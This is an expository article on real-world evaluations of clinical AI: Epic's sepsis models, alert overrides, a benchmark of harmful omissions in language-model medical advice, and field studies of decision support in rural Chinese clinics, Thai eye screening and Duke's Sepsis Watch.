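### A score that follows the doctor

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well the same model worked before doctors suspected sepsis. Records do not show when suspicion begins, so the researchers used the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of it. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The table shows the results for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

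| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, then, the model did no better than guessing.

A likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics. Patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so a model trained on past records will tend to raise the score when antibiotics appear. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score goes up. The prediction is now more accurate because it includes the doctor's suspicion, but for the same reason it gives that doctor no new information. It might still inform a colleague who has not seen the order.

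This does not explain the whole fall, because a model also has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model for comparison that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it depended more on what doctors had done. The method of comparison may also have lowered the result, because the researchers used each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis often had days to reach a high score, while half of those with sepsis met the definition within five hours.

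Epic replied that hospitals using the same model with different workflows had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and seeing 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Those results come from live care, so they also depend on who receives an alert and what that person does next. A hospital could get some benefit from a weak model by organising a good response to its alerts.

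### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, and it defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. Epic said hospitals using it had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review.

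*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before a doctor's first order were counted, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The old version is still relevant because more than 100 health care organisations were using it in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

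In that study, staff were receiving the new version's alerts, which could have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the model without showing staff its alerts at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model's AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

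In the Massachusetts study, about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to distinguish from those who did. Doctors are more likely to be unsure about the patients who were admitted, and among them the AUC was 0.75.

Results can depend even more on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the new version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays, without retraining it locally. They first used one score per stay, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then checked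 the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse faces, because nurses have to judge each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC further, to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful. Retraining probably helps, since all four health systems in the larger study had done it and reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on a similar test with a 12-hour window. Even at those systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

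In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts this new target a few hours ahead can therefore still alert clinicians too late.

The version of Sepsis-3 used in the four-system study also counts only patients who had a culture and received antibiotics. The researchers found no differences in accuracy by race, sex or age beyond those explained by the groups' different rates of sepsis. But if doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients are counted as not having it, and this check would not reveal the disparity. The cost-predicting software passed a similar test of how well it predicted costs.

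### What a dismissed alert means

An override is a clinician's dismissal of an alert or suggestion. Hospitals can easily count overrides from their software's logs, but a high rate does not prove that the system fails to serve its users. The 2021 Michigan figures show why. The model flagged 6,971 stays, which would have meant 6,971 alerts if it had sent one for each.

| Patients flagged | Number | Likely effect of dismissing the alert |
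|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 6,128 | Saves work and avoids unnecessary drugs |
| Sepsis, antibiotics in time | 660 | Little, because the doctor acted anyway |
| Sepsis, antibiotics late or never | 183 | Loses a chance to treat the patient sooner |

A doctor who acted only on the 183 alerts that mattered would override 97 percent of all alerts without harming anyone. A doctor who overrode half of the alerts could dismiss all 183 and still look better in a report to management, because the override rate would be lower.

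Even with the newer version, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients in the four-system study did not develop sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases. A clinician with perfect judgement would override at least that share of alerts. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the alerts' positive predictive value and what happened to the patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed. A very low rate might mean that clinicians rely too much on the alerts.

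Frequent overrides show that a system takes up staff time for little return, but auditors cannot tell from them whether the model has the wrong target, the threshold is too low or the alert comes too late. Doctors may click the same button whether they disagree with the alert, have already treated the patient or are busy with an emergency.

### Harmful advice from language models

Auditors compare a language model's advice with expert judgement because there is no single outcome to check it against. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A panel of 29 doctors rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from wrongly taking or omitting it.

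The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22 percent of cases, and the best did so in about 9 percent. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6 percent of the severe errors and about half of all harmful errors. The test itself explains part of the 76.6 percent but not all of it, since omissions made up 64 percent of severe errors when the researchers picked actions at random. Omissions are hard to spot because every sentence in the answer may be correct.

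The safest models showed moderate restraint, which the researchers measured by how well a model avoided recommendations of doubtful value. The most restrained models tended to leave out necessary steps. A prompt that made GPT-5 less restrained improved its safety, but a similar change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe.

Models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (0.61), and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers (0.64), so each benchmark accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in safety. Scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, had no statistically significant correlation with safety. A hospital that chose a model by its medical exam results could therefore get one that often leaves out urgent steps.

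Offering every patient only reassurance would have caused potentially severe harm in 29 percent of cases, a higher rate than any of the models had. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internal medicine doctors, who answered some of the same questions and could use ordinary reference sources but not AI. Most of the models date from 2025, so current ones may have different error rates. Most of the cases were not urgent, and the panel ignored cost and the burden on the health system. A model could therefore get full marks for recommending a test that the patient's clinic cannot provide.

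### What records leave out

Audits are good at finding goal mismatches because the data often include both the training target and a closer measure of what the clinician wants, such as cost alongside illness, or the time of a diagnosis alongside the time of an order. They cannot identify workflow mismatches in the same way. For example, a log may show that an alert appeared at 2:10, but not that the nurse was helping another patient to the toilet.

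Audits sometimes find signs of a workflow problem. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and before a blood count was ready, so the model could not have warned anyone about them. The records do not show whether the laboratory was slow, the waiting room was full or nobody had yet drawn the blood. The first order is also only a rough guide to when a doctor began to suspect sepsis, because the doctor may have asked a nurse to watch the patient an hour earlier without leaving a record.

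## A field study in rural clinics near Beijing

Researchers have to visit clinics to see what the records leave out. For *“Brilliant AI Doctor” in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) visited six clinics in Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing. All 18 clinics there had received an AI decision support system called Brilliant Doctor in early 2019. The researchers found that the system suited a clinic that was less busy and better equipped than any of the six.

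The researchers had no connection with the company that developed the system or the agency that deployed it. They learned of the deployment from MIT Technology Review's *AI in health care* (2019), a report that the Chinese technology company Baidu sponsored. According to that report, AI was guiding doctors to treatment decisions "with greater speed and certainty". Baidu bought Brilliant Doctor shortly after the fieldwork ended.

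The fieldwork took place in the summer of 2019, six months after the clinics got the system. Wang and colleagues asked all 18 clinics to take part, and six agreed. The heads of those clinics helped recruit 22 clinicians: 11 physicians, seven surgeons and four doctors of traditional Chinese medicine, who had been in practice for six to 32 years. The researchers watched the clinicians work for four to six hours a day for ten days, and asked about anything puzzling once a task was over. They also interviewed each participant for 40 to 60 minutes.

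### Typing in or clicking through

Brilliant Doctor opens in a window beside the electronic health record. It lists possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score, followed by suggested tests, treatments and drugs. For one patient, the scores were 54.44 percent for a heart attack and 2.69 percent for gastritis. The window also has a search engine for medical information and a collection of similar cases from leading hospitals.

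Clinicians can enter patient information in two ways. They can type notes into the record as they always have, and the system picks out the symptoms and updates its list of diagnoses as they type. Alternatively, they can click through about 50 questions on symptoms, medical history and matters such as diet and emotional state. The system then proposes several diagnoses, and when the clinician chooses one, it writes the text for the record.

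The designers meant the second method to save work, since the system fills in the record at the end. But answering the questions usually took at least ten minutes, and clinicians rarely used the method. One doctor tried it a couple of times and then gave up. Some questions were ones that doctors there do not normally ask, such as whether the patient is married, and the doctor had to tick "Not applicable" to reach the next page.

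Clinicians objected to the time the questions took. They also wanted to rely on their own knowledge and experience, but the questions forced them to reason in the system's order. A doctor who suspects a chest infection after two answers has little use for the next 48 questions, though a fixed list may sometimes catch something the doctor would have missed.

Typing notes takes less time, but the quality of the suggestions depends on how complete the notes are. To get accurate suggestions, the doctor has to ask about past illnesses, current medicines and emotional state, and write down the answers. Clinicians described these questions as "nice to have" but said they could not ask them all. Nurses might have collected some of the information beforehand, but the clinics were short of nurses. The doctors therefore typed brief notes, which gave the system little information, and they saw little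 reason to type more when they read its suggestions.

### The textbook visit and the observed visit

Wang and colleagues divide a visit into six steps. In the clinics these steps overlapped, but the designers of Brilliant Doctor had assumed that a clinician would have a few minutes for each step and finish it before starting the next.

| Step | Textbook workflow | Observed workflow |
|---|---|---|
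| 1. Ask about symptoms | The doctor listens to the patient | The doctor asks and types at the same time |
| 2. Enter symptoms in the record | The doctor writes them up, with the patient's history | Merged with step 1, often with little history |
| 3. Decide on a diagnosis | The doctor considers the possibilities | The doctor has decided by the end of the typing |
| 4. Record the diagnosis | A separate entry | The doctor keeps typing without a pause |
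| 5. Choose tests, treatment or drugs | The doctor makes a decision | The doctor stops to discuss the options with the patient |
| 6. Record the plan | A separate entry | The doctor completes the record |
| Whole visit | At least 10 minutes | About 2 to 4 minutes |

Brilliant Doctor offers help in steps 2 through 6. A list of possible diagnoses is most useful after the doctor has heard the symptoms and before the doctor has decided, but the observed workflow leaves hardly any time between the two. The only real pause comes at step 5, when the doctor and patient discuss which treatment the patient prefers. Many of these patients are poor, so the conversation is often about money, and the system has no information about a patient's income or insurance.

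A clinician in these clinics typically sees about 75 patients a day. At ten minutes each, the visits would take

75 × 10 minutes = 750 minutes = 12.5 hours.

At three minutes each, the middle of the observed range, they take

75 × 3 minutes = 225 minutes = 3.75 hours.

The figure of 75 may describe a busy day. One doctor reported that two clinicians saw an average of 150 patients a day, also 75 each, towards the end of the year, the busiest season. On a day half as busy, ten-minute visits would take each clinician 6.25 hours, which is possible but leaves little time for anything else.

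Short visits are common in Chinese primary care. For a later chatbot project, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, collected recordings of 515 consultations from rural clinics and urban community health centres in 11 provinces. Average lengths ranged from 1.55 to 3.98 minutes. Daily patient numbers vary much more. According to *The Willingness of Doctors to Adopt Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), doctors at China's public hospitals average 7.1 outpatient visits a day, though doctors in primary care see more patients. At ten minutes each, seven visits take just over an hour. The same software could therefore fit into the working day at some sites but not at others.

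The total of 3.75 hours is less than half of an eight-hour day, so it doesn't fully explain why doctors felt they had no time. A likelier explanation is that many patients arrive at the same time. They walk in without appointments, crowd into the consulting room and interrupt with questions. If 20 people are waiting, a ten-minute visit instead of a three-minute one makes each of them wait seven minutes longer, or 140 minutes in all. The doctor has to face them while they wait, even if the clinic is quiet later in the day.

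### Advice that the clinic cannot use

Clinics like these belong to the lowest of the three tiers in China's health system. They treat minor illness, renew prescriptions and refer patients to hospitals. Rural residents have to visit their local clinic before they can go to a higher-tier hospital, even when they obviously need one. In Pinggu, the 18 clinics and two hospitals serve more than 400,000 people.

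Participants estimated that 80 percent of their patients, which would be 60 out of 75, come for a refill or a referral. A patient who has taken the same blood pressure drug for years needs a new prescription, not a list of diagnoses, but the Brilliant Doctor window opens with every record. If a doctor used the 50 questions only for the other 15 patients and spent three minutes on everybody else, the day's visits would take 5.5 hours instead of 12.5. That is much more reasonable, but most of those 15 patients have minor illnesses that the clinic can treat. The system might help more by identifying the few who seem to have a minor illness but need a hospital.

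Even good advice often did not change a patient's care. One surgeon described an older man with a history of bronchitis who had recently had flu, was short of breath, and might have had pneumonia or emphysema. Brilliant Doctor can suggest the right tests for such a patient, including a CT scan. But the clinic could do only basic tests, such as blood and urine tests and an electrocardiogram. None of the six clinics had a CT scanner, so the surgeon would refer the man to a hospital with or without the suggestion.

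Brilliant Doctor also recommended drugs that the clinic did not have, because it had no link to the pharmacy's system. National policy prevents first-tier clinics from stocking certain medicines, and their pharmacies run out of others. Brilliant Doctor had no proper link to the laboratory's system either, so doctors could not order a suggested test by clicking on it, and missing test results could make the suggested diagnoses less accurate.

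The rules also limit what a doctor may record. A clinician in a first-tier clinic who suspects hypertension may write only that the patient has high blood pressure and needs further examination, because the diagnosis has to come from a hospital. Doctors in these clinics therefore cannot record a diagnosis that an AI system suggests, even if it is correct.

An insurer can also refuse to pay if a diagnosis or prescription triggers one of its alerts, for example for overuse of antibiotics, and the responsible clinician then has to cover the cost personally. Before accepting a suggested drug, a doctor therefore has to consider whether it would work, whether the pharmacy has it, whether the patient can afford it and whether the insurer will object. Brilliant Doctor addresses only whether the drug would work. Some patients also use another person's card to get better insurance cover, so the history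 on the screen may be someone else's.

Half of the participants worked in specialties that the system barely covered. It had no codes for diagnoses in traditional Chinese medicine and did not recommend traditional Chinese remedies. Surgeons complained that it dealt poorly with wounds and fractures. One surgeon had last found it useful for a patient with abdominal pain rather than a surgical problem. These clinicians could still use it for some patients, because staff shortages require specialists in first-tier clinics to also qualify and work as general physicians.

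### How the clinicians worked around it

Staff develop workarounds, or unofficial ways of getting work done, when a system's official procedure takes too long or does not work. In Pinggu, the most important workarounds were templates in the electronic health record. Doctors prepared a standard text for each common type of visit, such as a hypertension refill, and reused it. One doctor said that a visit with a template takes two minutes, including questions and prescription. The template completes the record as the rules require, but it gives the decision support system very little information about the patient's condition that day.

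Clinicians kept handwritten lists of which drugs they could prescribe and which were in stock, and updated them every week. If they prescribed a drug that had run out, the pharmacy phoned to ask them to change the prescription, and they corrected the list. These lists contained the information that Brilliant Doctor needed from the pharmacy but could not get. One physician expected that doctors would use Brilliant Doctor much more if it were linked to the pharmacy system.

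Doctors' simplest workaround was to minimise the window or drag it aside, because it took up a third of the screen and, on some monitors, covered the buttons for saving or closing the record. With the window out of sight, a doctor can miss a helpful suggestion. Doctors also skipped warnings when the list grew too long to read without scrolling.

Doctors also neglected the system for more ordinary reasons. Most participants had received very little training, and a few had never discovered the collection of similar cases. The system did not explain why it marked one drug "proceed with caution" and another "critically forbidden", so doctors had to investigate for themselves. Low confidence scores, such as 30 percent, made them unwilling to trust a diagnosis. Some of the system's information was also incomplete. One surgeon followed its dose of one pill a day for tamsulosin, a prostate drug,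 but some patients took two without asking and said it worked well. The surgeon checked the instructions in the pharmacy and found that they allowed one or two.

### What they valued

Wang and colleagues report that 18 of 20 clinicians thought the system already helped with parts of their work. The researchers interviewed 22 people and do not explain why this total is 20.

Doctors in small clinics seldom see unusual diseases and may mistake one for something familiar. Several doctors in the study liked seeing the system's list of other possible diagnoses. Many also used the list to check a diagnosis they had already made, and one said that a match gave a doctor more confidence. That confidence may be partly misplaced, because the system works from the doctor's own notes. If those notes leave out an important symptom, the system may well suggest the same wrong diagnosis. Some participants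 feared that heavy use would make doctors rely too much on the system and erode their skills.

The search engine was popular for looking up drugs. The clinics' computers had no internet connection, for security reasons, so doctors had previously searched on their phones, called the pharmacy or kept a spreadsheet of side effects and doses. Some doctors studied the system's similar cases when they had no patients. One physician valued the warnings about drugs that interact badly, such as dipyridamole and aspirin. Before the system arrived, staff had put a table on the wall with lines joining incompatible drugs.

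Doctors could use all of these features without changing how they ran a visit. They opened the search engine only when they had a question, and the interaction warnings relied on prescriptions they had to enter anyway. The features also supported tasks that the clinicians had found worth doing by hand. These parts of Brilliant Doctor therefore had good task-technology fit, unlike the 50 questions in the same window.

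Many clinicians said they would prefer an assistant that does low-level work and leaves the diagnosis to them. One physician suggested putting the AI in the lobby as a receptionist, where it could ask the screening questions, direct patients to the right department and have some of the information ready before the visit. The questions would be much the same, but patients would answer them while waiting, and the doctor would not have to type.

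### How far the findings reach

The six clinics volunteered, and their heads helped choose whom the researchers met. As a result, clinicians may have been more polite about a government-backed system, or the clinics with the most complaints may have been the most willing to talk, so the 80 percent and the 18 out of 20 are weak evidence about rural clinics in general. The description of how clinicians work is more reliable, because the researchers watched them work and because facts such as the lack of a CT scanner don't depend on opinion.

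Wang and colleagues did not interview patients, who might gladly wait longer for a more thorough visit or might resent a doctor who looks at a screen. One surgeon thought that many patients come mainly for a conversation and that the doctor's words can do more than the medicine, but only the patients could confirm that.

The study also lacks usage logs, which would help because its accounts of use conflict. The researchers report that clinicians rarely used the system, yet one doctor searched it "very often" and many said they frequently checked their diagnoses with it. Perhaps they ignored most of the window and relied on one or two features. Logs could settle this and show whether use rose in quiet hours, as expected if the queue was the main obstacle. All six clinics had heavy workloads, poor training and an awkward window, so observation alone cannot show how much each affected use.

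The researchers also did not measure patients' health, which requires a design such as the randomised trial in Kenya reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the doctors who ignored Brilliant Doctor missed diagnoses that it would have caught.

Finally, the study covered one product in 2019, and its technology may not have been the best available even then. Wang and colleagues argue that a more accurate algorithm would not change their findings. They are right about the missing scanner, the pharmacy and the rules on diagnosis, but less convincing about the typing. They propose software that listens to the conversation and fills in the record, which, if it worked well, would remove much of the conflict between taking a full history and keeping the visit to three minutes.

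### Later evidence from Chinese primary care

A more recent project in Anhui province had the same workflow problem with a much simpler tool. In *Implementing multi-component intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing in primary care*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 practitioners from township health centres in a trial of ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing. The trial included a website that summarised national guidelines and reminded doctors that most respiratory infections do not need antibiotics. The practitioners already had to use the province's record system, Zhiyi, during each visit. Using the website as well meant they had to ask questions and enter information twice, and they reported that this doubled the consultation time. Most used the website only a few times.

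Some doctors noted down patients' details during busy hours and entered them in the website later, when it was quiet. This supports the idea that the queue matters more than the total number of hours. By then those patients had already been treated, so the advice was no use to them. The research team then produced a one-page paper version, which practitioners kept in a drawer or on the desk and used more often. The website did not use machine learning, so opaque or inaccurate predictions cannot explain why doctors avoided it. The trial reduced prescribing, but it also included training, patient leaflets and a public letter of commitment, so it is hard to tell how much the decision aid contributed.

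Language models have since spread quickly. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in Zhejiang province in which 64.3 percent of general practitioners said they used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Doctors can consult such a model when they choose, much as the Pinggu clinicians used their search engine. Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe long-standing obstacles, including frequent errors in Chinese health records and systems that do not exchange data, and they found few randomised trials.

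Some of the reported benefits are hard to interpret. At one hospital in Mianyang, according to the review, DeepSeek saved 15 to 20 minutes per patient encounter and let general practitioners see about 30 percent more patients a day. If shorter encounters alone explained the increase, each would previously have lasted more than an hour. The saving must therefore include time spent outside the conversation with the doctor, such as on follow-up work, and a clinic where the whole visit takes three minutes cannot save as much per visit.

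Newer models can also give advice that a small clinic cannot use. UNSW (2025) describes a test of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot in 384 consultations with simulated patients who had asthma or unstable angina. The chatbot made the correct diagnosis in 77.3 percent of consultations, more often than primary care providers in China, but recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9 percent. In Pinggu, doctors would often have to either send the patient to a hospital for such tests or ignore another suggestion.

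Unlike interviews, prescription records can show whether a system changes what doctors do. The Chinese-language study *The Effect of Adopting a Diagnosis and Treatment Support System on the Diversity of Doctors' Prescriptions* (Cui, Xie and Lü, 2024) used data from the health authority of a provincial capital to compare institutions that adopted a decision support system at different times. It found that doctors prescribed a narrower range of drugs after adoption, and that the size of the effect depended on the institution's tier. The researchers were concerned about unnecessary drugs, and a narrower range may mean fewer of them, but it does not by itself show that patients did better.

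China aims to have AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030, according to *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a planned study in Inner Mongolia that would fill several gaps left by the Pinggu study. The researchers intend to interview clinicians who use the tools heavily, rarely or never, as well as patients, managers and vendors, and to consult system logs where available. They will also survey at least 482 patients.

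### Asking the questions before the visit

Tao and colleagues have since run a large test of the suggestion of a receptionist in the lobby, though in hospitals rather than village clinics. They built PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history on a phone and writes a report for the doctor. They randomly assigned patients at two large teaching hospitals in western China to use PreA before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly, and analysed the results of 2,069 patients.

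Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the PreA chatbot. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it without help and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. The doctor spent 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report, so it saved the doctor a little over a minute per patient. Patients who used PreA rated communication with the doctor as easier, at 3.99 on a five-point scale compared with 3.44, although they knew which group they were in.

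In a separate, non-randomized comparison, doctors in the trial saw about 29 patients per shift, while similar doctors outside it saw about 25. Doctors may therefore have spent some of the time saved on additional patients instead of longer conversations, a use of time that might suit managers more than patients.

The trial does not show that taking a history in advance was enough to save the time, because PreA's reports also contained suggested diagnoses and tests, as *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (2026) points out. The result also may not hold in Pinggu. The trial accepted only people who could communicate by mobile phone, and the Pinggu clinicians said that many of their patients could not use a computer. PreA accepts spoken answers and uses simple language, which should help.

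Before the trial, the researchers also trained PreA further on the recorded consultations from rural clinics and community health centres to make it resemble local practice, but this made it worse. In tests with 300 simulated patients, the retrained version failed to offer a needed diagnosis for 30 percent and to suggest needed tests for 39 percent. It reproduced the doctors' omissions and their unfriendly tone. Designers have to respect the three-minute limit on visits, but doctors often skip questions they would ask if they had more time.

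## Observation in other hospitals and clinics

Some of the problems in Pinggu came from Chinese rules on what a small clinic may diagnose or stock, but others could have happened anywhere. Field studies in other countries help distinguish the two. Researchers have observed nurses using AI for eye screening in Thailand and for sepsis in North Carolina, as well as radiologists and surgeons doing work that developers hope AI will support.

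### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60 percent of people with diabetes every year. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the country has about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists.

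Google developed a deep learning system (a neural network with many layers) that checks a photo of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy and can give a result in less than ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. They visited the clinics regularly over eight months, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020). Beede worked for Google, and the fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's accuracy.

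Before the clinics got the system, a nurse photographed each patient's eyes and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere. Nurses usually emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photos at once and got the results one to two weeks later. If a photo looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message, hoping for a quick reply, but replies usually took days. Beede and colleagues report that most nurses were comfortable judging whether a patient had the disease but did not know how to judge its severity. An immediate result would therefore help both the nurse and the patient.

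Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed the system to reject photos below a certain quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the photos. Nurses spent time retaking or editing these photos, sometimes without success. Patients with rejected photos had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

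The system also had to upload each photo over the internet. At one clinic, the connection was so slow that the model's own speed hardly mattered. A nurse there told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff had screened only ten in the first two hours, an average of 12 minutes per patient.

The system did help when it worked. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients alone and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Patients did not much mind whether a person or a computer read their photos, and cared more about what the visit would be like.

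### What happens to the rejected photos

Rejecting a poor photo makes sense because a blurred or dark area may hide signs of disease, and a patient who wrongly gets a clean result may lose sight before the next screening. But a rejection improves the model's accuracy figures without settling what should happen to the patient.

As an invented example, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. Two hundred patients have poor photos, and 20 of them have the disease. On clear photos, the model correctly identifies 90 percent of patients with the disease and 95 percent of those without it. On poor photos, those rates fall to 70 and 80 percent. The clinic can let the model grade every photo, or reject the poor ones and refer those 200 patients to an eye hospital.

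| | Grade every photo | Reject poor photos and refer the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the photos graded | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| Patients referred | 158 | 308 |
| Referred patients who have the disease | 86 | 92 |
| Patients with the disease whom the hospital sees, if it has room for 150 | About 82 | About 45 |

Rejecting poor photos makes the model more accurate and, if the eye hospital can see everyone, helps find six more people with the disease. But it also sends 180 healthy people to the hospital because of a bad photo. If the hospital can see only 150 patients and sees them in no particular order, healthy people take many of the places and it finds only about half as many cases. Thailand wanted the system because it had so few specialists, so a strict rule suits it much less than it suits a country with plenty of them.

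Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, points out that the trip was also hard on patients, who had to take time off work, travel further from home and worry about a possible false positive. Nurses were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected photo showed no disease. They may often have been right, but nobody could be sure without a specialist's opinion.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photos together with the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This spares many patients a journey but uses some of the specialist time the system was supposed to save. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who heads a company with its own AI for retinal disease, told MIT Technology Review that an AI system has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty rather than simply reject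 it.

Poor photos are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that at Temple University in Philadelphia, screening photos from nine primary care sites were three times more likely to be unusable than those from two eye clinics. A developer who tests a model on photos from eye clinics can easily underestimate how often it will reject photos from primary care, where most of the screening is supposed to happen.

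### Referrals that patients did not follow

In their accuracy study in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) concluded that the system detected diabetic retinopathy about as well as retina specialists. For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs.

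But Rajavithi Hospital's *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, the registration of a follow-up trial, states that very few of the patients referred in the Thai project went to see a doctor. This limits what better detection can achieve. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and one in five of those referred attends. Given the sensitivity of each, 17 would reach a doctor if specialists read the photos and 18 if the system did. Raising attendance to 25 percent would help more than switching to the system, even if specialists kept reading all the photos.

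*Cost-utility analysis of deep learning and trained human graders* mentions contrary findings that patients were more likely to follow a referral after AI screening, perhaps because they got the result while still at the clinic. Both reports could be true if attendance rose from a very low level. The follow-up trial is intended to settle the question by combining the AI with a referral-tracking system for 1,600 patients and counting how many complete the visit.

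Even full attendance at screening might not be enough, because specialist care may not be available to the extra patients that screening finds, as Yuan and Lee (2022) warn in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. They also consider several of the system's supposed advantages unproven, including better attendance and more objective judgements of photo quality than hurried staff can make.

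### Telephone calls about sepsis

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina avoided some of these problems by building a system for its own emergency department, which receives about 80,000 visits a year. The system, Sepsis Watch, uses a deep learning model to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, and updates the estimate hourly. Duke trained the model on data from 42,000 of its own patients' stays.

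*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke's experience with an earlier alert system suggested that frontline staff, who already had alert fatigue, might be the wrong people to receive sepsis warnings. The clinical team chose the rapid response nurses instead, who help when a patient elsewhere in the hospital suddenly gets worse.

These nurses monitor the emergency department remotely, on a tablet that shows a coloured card for every patient. Yellow, orange and red cards mean low, medium and high risk, and a black card means the patient already meets Duke's criteria for sepsis. For a red or black card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps make sure staff order and complete the recommended tests and treatment.

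According to PS News (2023), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch for two years. Elish's early fieldwork at Duke included about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and a heart intensive care unit, and about 20 hours of interviews. Elish also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with some of the system's developers, so she was not a complete outsider.

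Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. They did not watch the calls, but people on both sides described them. Four of the 15 had helped to design the programme, which may have made the accounts more favourable.

### Patients who still looked well

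Many disagreements were about patients whose vital signs were stable. Doctors saw no reason to treat someone who did not look septic. One nurse replied that the point was to catch patients before they became unstable, and called this "the biggest piece people don't get."

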